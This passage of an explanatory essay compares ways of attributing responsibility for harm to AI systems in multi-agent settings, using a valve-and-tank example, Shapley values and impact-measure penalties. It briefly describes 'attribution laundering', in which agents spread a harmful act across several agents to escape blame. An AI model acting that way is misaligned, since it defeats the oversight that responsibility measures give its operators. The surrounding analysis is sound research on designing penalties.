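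The totals also differ. Under the inaction baseline, if Ben's score follows the same rule, the two scores add up to 2 with the wide drain and 0 with the narrow one. The degree of responsibility gives totals of 2 and 1, and the Shapley value always gives 1.

### Two AI systems at the valves

A total of 0 is a practical problem if a second AI system replaces Ben. With the narrow drain, each system's baseline already includes the flood the other would have caused, so neither penalty discourages the overflow, even though the floor would have stayed dry if both had done nothing.

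Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, measure the gap between removing a whole group and removing its members one at a time. Let v be the reduction in the probability of harm when an agent or group is removed. Their index is

ρ = [v(whole group) − sum of v(each member)] / v(whole group)

With the narrow drain, removing either system changes nothing and removing both prevents the flood, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. With the wide drain, removing either one prevents the flood, so ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 means that the combination produced the harm and no single member was decisive.

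Sardianos and colleagues worry that agents might deliberately spread a harmful act among several interchangeable agents so that none of them passes the but-for test. They call this *attribution laundering*. However, engineers also build in redundancy to make systems reliable, so a warning based on redundancy could raise many false alarms. The index has not yet been calibrated. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an example with two polluting factories to study a related *responsibility gap*, in which a group's choices lead to harm but no individual counts as responsible.

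The Shapley value leaves no such gap at the tank, and Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend it to agents whose actions have uncertain effects. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2, and the second with a probability of 0.6. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if that group acts as it did and the others do their best to prevent one:

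| Cars that act as they did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The first car's responsibility is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car gets more because its brakes were more likely to work. The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because a crash had a probability of 0.12 even if both cars braked. For the two valves, the method gives ½ each under both rules.

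Mu and Najib also let agents weigh responsibility against reward when choosing how to act, and show how to find stable combinations of strategies. Responsibility then works much like the penalty in an impact measure, except that an AI system at the narrow drain would receive a penalty of ½ instead of 0.

### Agents who respond to one another

Over a longer period, agents react to each other's actions, and each usually sees only part of the situation. Computer scientists model this as a decentralized decision process. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) argue that both the but-for test and Halpern's revised definition can identify the wrong actions as causes in such settings, because they ignore what each agent knew when it acted.

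Triantafyllou and Radanovic's definition of a cause compares the information each agent has in the actual and imagined versions of events. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in both. Another agent's action can be held fixed or changed as a background condition only if that agent would have had different information. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) calculates an agent's degree of responsibility by dividing the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the background conditions, then taking the highest value that any cause gives.

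This gives the AI system's opening of its valve a degree of ½ in the preempted flood. If the system had left its valve shut, Ben would not have seen any water. His information would have been different, so his valve may stay shut as a background condition, and the system's opening is then one of two actions. When Ben and the system act at the same moment, the definition still gives 1 with the wide drain and ½ with the narrow one.

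Counting an agent's own actions together also matters if the degree is used as a penalty. Suppose one AI system controls two valves and opens both, although either would flood the floor. If each opening counted separately, the system's degree would be ½, so it could lower its penalty by taking a second harmful action. Counting the two actions together gives the system a degree of 2/2 = 1.

In simulated rounds of the card game Goofspiel, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that existing definitions often broke the researchers' rules about information. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the method. Calculating responsibility exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations to check grows quickly, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic use a search that tests promising combinations first. It almost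 always beat simpler methods in three card games. But when chance events are hidden, even unlimited computing power may not give a good estimate.

Other work separates an action's direct effect from its effect on other agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI system that recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have responded differently, not because the treatment was better. A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), describes a simulated patient who would have had an 82 percent chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI system at one step. About 46 percent of the override's effect came from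 how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and 54 percent from the change in the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value to divide that 46 percent between the clinician and the AI system.

An inaction baseline makes no such division. If Ben opens his valve only because he sees the AI system open its own, the measure charges the system 1 with either drain, and that charge includes any part of the effect that came about through Ben's decision.

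### Which measures have faced human judges

Psychologists have tested the degree of responsibility and both selection models against people's ratings, with the mixed results described earlier. Researchers have tested impact measures mainly on simulated agents. Turner and colleagues, for example, chose one side effect for each small grid world and deducted 2 points from an agent's performance score if that side effect occurred. Such tests show whether an impact measure's penalty changes an agent's behavior, but not whether people would agree with that penalty.

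Earlier experiments provide some indirect evidence. For a single outcome, the inaction baseline makes the same predictions as the but-for test, which predicted participants' judgments in the triangle game less well than the degree of responsibility did. The Shapley value gives every member of a team the same share when all of them fail, whether the team needed every success or only one, but participants held members more responsible when the team needed every success. But participants gave the balls almost the same ratings in the joint causation and overdetermination clips, as the Shapley value predicts.

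Papers that propose new formal measures sometimes rely on evidence for older ones. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a shooter whose method is certain to work a score of ½ and a poisoner whose poison sometimes fails 5/24, while Halpern and Pearl's approach gives both a 1. The paper cites the triangle game as evidence that people's judgments of responsibility are graded, but that experiment did not test the new scores. Sardianos and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, a 2026 study in which Saxena and colleagues examined people's judgments about agents who act in sequence. No formal measure in that study consistently matched those judgments.

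## Whether impact measures should copy human judgments

If people judge the tank case as they judged other overdetermined outcomes, they will hold Ann partly responsible for the flood when the drain is narrow. An impact measure with an inaction baseline gives an AI system in her place no penalty. A designer could change the measure to match people's judgments, or decide that those judgments are a poor guide to what an AI system should avoid. No published work appears to settle this for impact measures, so this section offers its own arguments for both sides, drawing on philosophers who ask what causal judgments are for.

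### The case for copying

If a penalty should track what people would hold the AI system responsible for, and people's judgments in experiments show what that is, then the penalty should copy those judgments.

Designers use impact measures because they can't list everything people care about, and people evidently care about a contributor's part in an overdetermined harm. Legal liability is another reason to copy human judgments. Courts hold both wrongdoers liable when each did enough to cause the harm alone, so the AI system's owner might have to pay for a flood that added nothing to the system's training penalty.

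Researchers who propose formal measures often want them to agree with intuition. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues write that measures based on their method should match human intuitions and norms before anyone uses them, especially in fields such as healthcare. They also use intuition to choose between methods. In their simulation of sepsis treatment, they expect the part of an effect that passes through the clinician to disappear if the clinician accepts all of the AI system's recommendations. Their measure falls to zero in that case, while an older one can stay positive.

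*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* tests attribution methods on an invented bank that checks men's credit scores but rejects all women without looking at theirs. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. It seems obvious that the bank rejected her for her gender. Under the but-for test, however, neither her gender nor her credit made a difference, because the bank would also have rejected a man with her credit score or a woman with a better one. In a second version, the bank checks the credit of one woman in five, and the paper sets seven requirements for any attribution score, including that Alice's gender must score higher than her credit. Judea Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency fails this requirement because it is 0.045 for her gender and 0.18 for her credit.

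These examples give less support for copying human judgments than they seem to. Both methods explain outcomes that have already happened, and neither paper proposes to train an AI system on human ratings. The intuitions are also largely the researchers' own. The seven requirements come from the literature on preemption and related cases, not from a survey about Alice. Researchers' intuitions can differ from other people's judgments. Philosophers intended several theories of causation to agree with ordinary attributions, but *Following the FAD* presents evidence that even theories that consider what is normal disagree with them in some simple cases.

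### What a penalty is for

A designer adds a penalty to change what an AI system does. The penalty succeeds if it prevents harm without unreasonable drawbacks, even if nobody would agree that the system deserved it.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use blame for this purpose. Their robots do no harm individually but cause side effects together. For example, several robots carrying large shelves through one narrow corridor can block it for human workers. A central program knows the penalty for each such situation and divides it among the robots in proportion to a weight. Apart from a tiny constant, the weight is

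½ × (largest possible penalty + reduction the robot could have achieved alone)

The robots then plan their routes again, avoiding side effects as far as their tasks allow.

Suppose two of these robots operate the valves, and a flood carries the maximum penalty of 1. With the wide drain, either robot alone could have prevented the flood, so each has a weight of 1. With the narrow drain, neither could have prevented it alone, so each has a weight of ½. In each case the two robots have equal weights, so each receives a penalty of ½, which is also its Shapley value.

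In a test with two real robots, 10.3 percent of the states they encountered involved side effects when they trained on these shares, compared with 40.3 percent when they ignored side effects and 38.9 percent when they trained on a *difference reward*. Like the inaction baseline, a difference reward considers only the difference each robot made by itself. The comparison was uneven because the blame-based robots also learned to predict penalties in situations they had not yet met. In simulations, however, the shares worked better than the difference reward even without this extra step. The simulated penalty leveled off as more robots joined, so an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor added almost nothing to it. If a robot is penalized only for the difference it makes, it has little reason to stay out of that corridor, just as the AI system has no reason to shut its valve when Ben's is open.

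Rustagi and Saisubramanian did not ask people whether the shares were fair, and some would probably seem unfair. Even a robot that could not have lowered the penalty receives part of it. When the penalty is at its maximum, that robot receives half as much as one that could have removed the penalty entirely. The shares still reduced side effects, which counts against the premise that a penalty has to match what people would hold a system responsible for.

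### What causal judgments are for

The other premise, that judgments in experiments show what people would hold an AI system responsible for, is uncertain because people may make causal judgments for a different purpose. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, point out that someone who knows how each event depends on the others can already predict outcomes and make plans. They argue that people also want to know which event was the cause because this directs their attention to good targets for intervention. A student who fails a test might have passed if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten her teacher, but only the drinking is worth thinking about.

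This would explain why people pick out abnormal events. Suppose a reviewer rejects any paper that uses "and" more than three times a page. Finding another reviewer will help with future papers, while avoiding "and" will not. In another example, a factory machine breaks down because nobody oiled it. Oiling it was Lauren's job, and Jane was supposed to leave it alone. Having Jane oil it might disrupt her own work, so it is better to make sure Lauren does it. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' average agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown was 3.34, compared with 0.37 for Jane.

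Hitchcock and Knobe's account gives a better argument for copying human judgments than an account based on blame, because a penalty is itself an intervention. If people pick out the contributor it would be most useful to change, a designer might sensibly penalize that contributor. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg measure the usefulness of an intervention by how much it changes the probability of the outcome. Suppose one contribution occurs 20 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Under the AND rule, controlling the rarer one changes the probability by 0.8, and controlling the more common one changes it by 0.2. Under the OR rule the figures swap, which matches the reversal in people's causal ratings.

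Now suppose the AI system opens its valve on 10 percent of days and Ben opens his on 90 percent. With the narrow drain, the system's valve changes the probability of a flood by 0.1 and Ben's changes it by 0.9, so Ben's valve is the better target. But the designer can train only the AI system, not Ben. The system's 0.1 also depends only on how often Ben opens his valve, whereas its score in the effect size model would rise from 0.10 to 0.30 if it opened its own valve on 90 percent of days instead of 10. A designer who wants to know how useful an intervention would be should therefore calculate its usefulness directly. Kirfel and colleagues similarly argue that a listener who fully understands a situation can work out the best action without being told which cause mattered most, although a hint saves effort.

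People also do not always select causes well. Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, gives the example of a meteor that hits Suzy's house and kills her. The meteor is far more abnormal than her being at home, but the best way to save her would have been to get her out of the house. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, argues that causal selection usually serves reasonable goals, but that people sometimes select the wrong causes for those goals. He concludes that the practice could be reformed.

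Preemption creates a conflict between prevention and retribution. Saving the bottle would have required stopping both Suzy and Billy, so Fischer argues that a concept of causation designed for prevention has little reason to distinguish between them. The distinction matters on a retributive view of responsibility, because only Suzy broke the bottle and this view treats punishing wrongdoers as valuable in itself. Someone who punishes to prevent future harm might blame Billy just as much for trying. Fischer suggests that we may need more than one concept of causation.

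Woodward reaches a similar conclusion in his reply to Thomas Blanchard's *Invariance and Causation by Absence*. He thinks normality matters most when people choose among several causes, because it helps them find a target for intervention. In overdetermination and preemption, he thinks people care more about *invariance*, the extent to which a causal relationship would still hold if circumstances changed. The link between the AI system's valve and the flood is more invariant with the narrow drain, because it holds whatever Ben does. A charge based on invariance would therefore be higher with the narrow drain, whereas the inaction baseline makes it lower.

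An instruction to copy human judgments is therefore incomplete. Woodward (2022), in *Mysteries of Actual Causation*, treats claims about what caused a particular event as answers to distinctive questions, and a designer would have to decide which question the penalty should answer. If the penalty followed people's ratings of the colliding balls, the system would receive almost the full penalty for the preempted flood, even though the floor would have been just as wet without its action.

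### Whose judgments to copy

People also disagree with each other. In Kirfel and colleagues' second experiment, each of 143 participants chose the better explanation of an outcome under both rules. The table shows how many preferred the abnormal cause and how many preferred the normal one.

| Choice under AND | Choice under OR | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Normal | 80 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 44 |
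| Normal | Normal | 16 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 3 |

Only 56 percent of participants showed the reversal that both selection models predict. When either cause alone was enough to produce the outcome, a third of participants chose the abnormal cause. A penalty that copied the majority's judgments would conflict with those of many people who have to work with the system.

Judgments also change in crowded scenes, where people seem to follow the collisions instead of imagining what would have happened otherwise. In a plant with a dozen valves, an impact measure based on such judgments might penalize the AI system for any water it released that reached the floor, even if that water made no difference to the outcome.

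Another problem is that participants who read the bank-hacking stories gave AI systems lower causal ratings than humans in the same roles. An impact measure that copied those ratings would penalize an AI system less than a person for the same action, such as opening a valve.

### One decision with the narrow drain

Suppose the AI system gains 0.2 by opening its valve, an overflow counts as a harm of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The drain is narrow, and Ben will open his valve whatever the system does. If the system leaves its valve shut, its gain and penalty are both zero, so it opens the valve if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.2.

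| Measure | Charge | Gain minus charge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 0 | 0.20 | open |
| Effect size, AI opens on 10% of days and Ben on 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | open |
| Effect size, AI opens on 90% of days and Ben on 10% | 0.94 | −0.74 | leave shut |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.50 | −0.30 | leave shut |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | −0.30 | leave shut |

The decisions in the last two rows depend on the weight of the penalty. If the weight is below 0.4, a charge of ½ gives a penalty of less than 0.2, and the system opens the valve. The weight doesn't affect the decision under the inaction baseline, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

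Under the effect size model, the charge also depends on how often the system opens its own valve. If opening the valve is worthwhile when the system rarely does so, the system will open it more often, and the charge will rise. When Ben's valve is open on 90 percent of days, the charge reaches 0.2 if the system opens its own on 37.5 percent. With a gain of 0.2, a system that opens its valve whenever the gain exceeds the charge would settle at about 37.5 percent, although nothing about the state of the floor favors that frequency.

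One objection to a penalty of ½ is that the system prevents nothing by leaving its valve shut, because Ben floods the floor either way. The total result is −1 if the system leaves the valve shut and −0.8 if it opens the valve and takes its gain of 0.2. The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value both give this penalty, so under either measure the system gives up the gain without preventing any harm.

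The Shapley value can also be too low. Suppose the drain is wide, Ben's valve is open and the system would gain 0.6 by opening its own. Doing so would now cause an avoidable flood, for a total result of −0.4. The inaction baseline and the degree of responsibility both give a penalty of 1, so the system leaves its valve shut. The Shapley value gives a penalty of only ½, so the system opens the valve for a net score of 0.1. As long as the system's actions don't affect Ben, the inaction baseline leads to the better decision with either drain.

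### When every system reasons this way

The objection is weaker if a second AI system with the same gain and the same kind of penalty replaces Ben. The table shows what the first system earns after the penalty with the narrow drain.

| Second system | First opens, inaction baseline | First opens, degree or Shapley value | First leaves its valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
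| leaves its valve shut | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 | 0 |

Under the inaction baseline, each system does better by opening its valve if it expects the other to open too. Both then gain 0.2 and receive no penalty, although the flood does 1 unit of harm and their combined gain is 0.4. If each expects the other to keep its valve shut, neither opens, but each then gains less than it would from the flood. With a penalty of ½, each system does better by keeping its valve shut, whatever the other does.

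People's reluctance to excuse either contributor makes sense here. A charge of ½ wastes 0.2 if only one system responds to it, but prevents a loss of 0.6 if both do. Splitting the charge equally also works reasonably well for larger groups. If six systems each gain 0.2 by opening their own valve, the charge on each falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, so all six open their valves. Their total gain of 1.2 is greater than the loss from the flood.

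A designer could get the same benefit without copying anyone's judgments. The measure could compare the outcome with what would have happened if *all* the AI systems had done nothing, and penalize each system that opened its valve by the whole difference. With two AI systems, each would face a penalty of 1 for opening its valve, so it would leave it shut. With one AI system and Ben, the penalty would be 0, so the system would open its valve and get its gain. But someone has to decide which systems belong to the group. If different companies own the two systems, each company's designer may treat the other's system as a fixed part of the environment, like Ben, in which case both systems will open their valves.

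### Copying pivotality but not normality

One middle position is to count how close a contributor was to changing the outcome, as people do, but to ignore how normal each contribution was. Including normality in a training penalty has bad effects even when only one AI system is involved. Suppose the drain is wide, the AI system opens its valve on 90 percent of days and Ben opens his on 10 percent. Today Ben's valve is open, so only the system can prevent the flood. Its penalty for opening its valve is 0.19 under the necessity-sufficiency model and 0.10 under the effect size model. Both are less than the gain of 0.2, so the system opens its valve and causes a flood, a loss of 1. The penalty for each flood shrinks as the system opens its valve more often, which gives it a reason to make a dangerous action routine.

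In the narrow drain example, copying abnormal deflation would weaken the designer's orders, because the system would receive a smaller penalty for opening its valve against orders than with permission.

Hitchcock and Knobe's reasons for paying attention to norms still apply to AI systems. A plant runs more smoothly if everyone keeps to their own job, including an AI system that operates one of the valves. But a designer can penalize disobedience separately, so that the penalty for the flood does not depend on whether Ben followed his own orders.

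This position has weaknesses too. If Quillien and Lucas are right that both influences come from the same imagined alternatives, the two may be impossible to separate in people's judgments. The degree of responsibility also fits people's ratings only roughly, as the experiments with votes and colliding balls showed. A designer who sets the penalty at ½ in the narrow-drain case is therefore following a formula more than people's judgments, and needs another reason to choose that formula, such as its effect when two AI systems operate the valves.

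### Explanation and liability

Another middle position is to use human judgments to explain outcomes and assign liability, but not to train AI systems. The argument for using them in explanations is strong, because people infer more from an explanation than its literal meaning. In Kirfel and colleagues' second experiment, participants tended to infer that both causes had been necessary when the explanation named an abnormal cause, and that either cause would have been enough when it named a normal one.

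Suppose an accident report says that the tank overflowed because the AI system opened its valve, and readers know that the system rarely opens it. They will probably infer that the drain is wide. If the drain is narrow, the report has misled them even though it contains no false statement, and they may think that controlling the AI system would be enough to prevent another overflow. The report's writer therefore has to consider how people ordinarily choose causes.

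Kirfel and colleagues point out that listeners could infer just as much if everyone's preferences were reversed, as long as speakers and listeners still shared them. So the writer of a report should follow people's habits because readers expect it, whether or not those habits pick out the right cause. This reason doesn't apply to a training penalty, which has no such readers. Triantafyllou and colleagues ask that measures match human intuitions, but this also suits reports better than training penalties, since they describe their method as a way to analyze decisions after the fact.

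Liability is harder to separate from training. If the AI system's owner expects to pay half the cost of an overdetermined flood, opening the valve to gain 0.2 leaves the owner 0.3 worse off overall. The owner then has a reason to train the system to leave its valve shut, even if its designers chose an inaction baseline. This would help if two companies owned the two systems, because each would have a reason to hold its system back without agreeing on a shared baseline. If Ben is going to flood the floor anyway, leaving the valve shut again wastes 0.2.

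Courts that followed people's judgments might also make Ben pay too much of the cost. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants held a human employee more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI system. If a judge or jury did the same with Ben, he would pay more than if Ann had been at the other valve. The owner would pay less and have a weaker reason to make the AI system safer.
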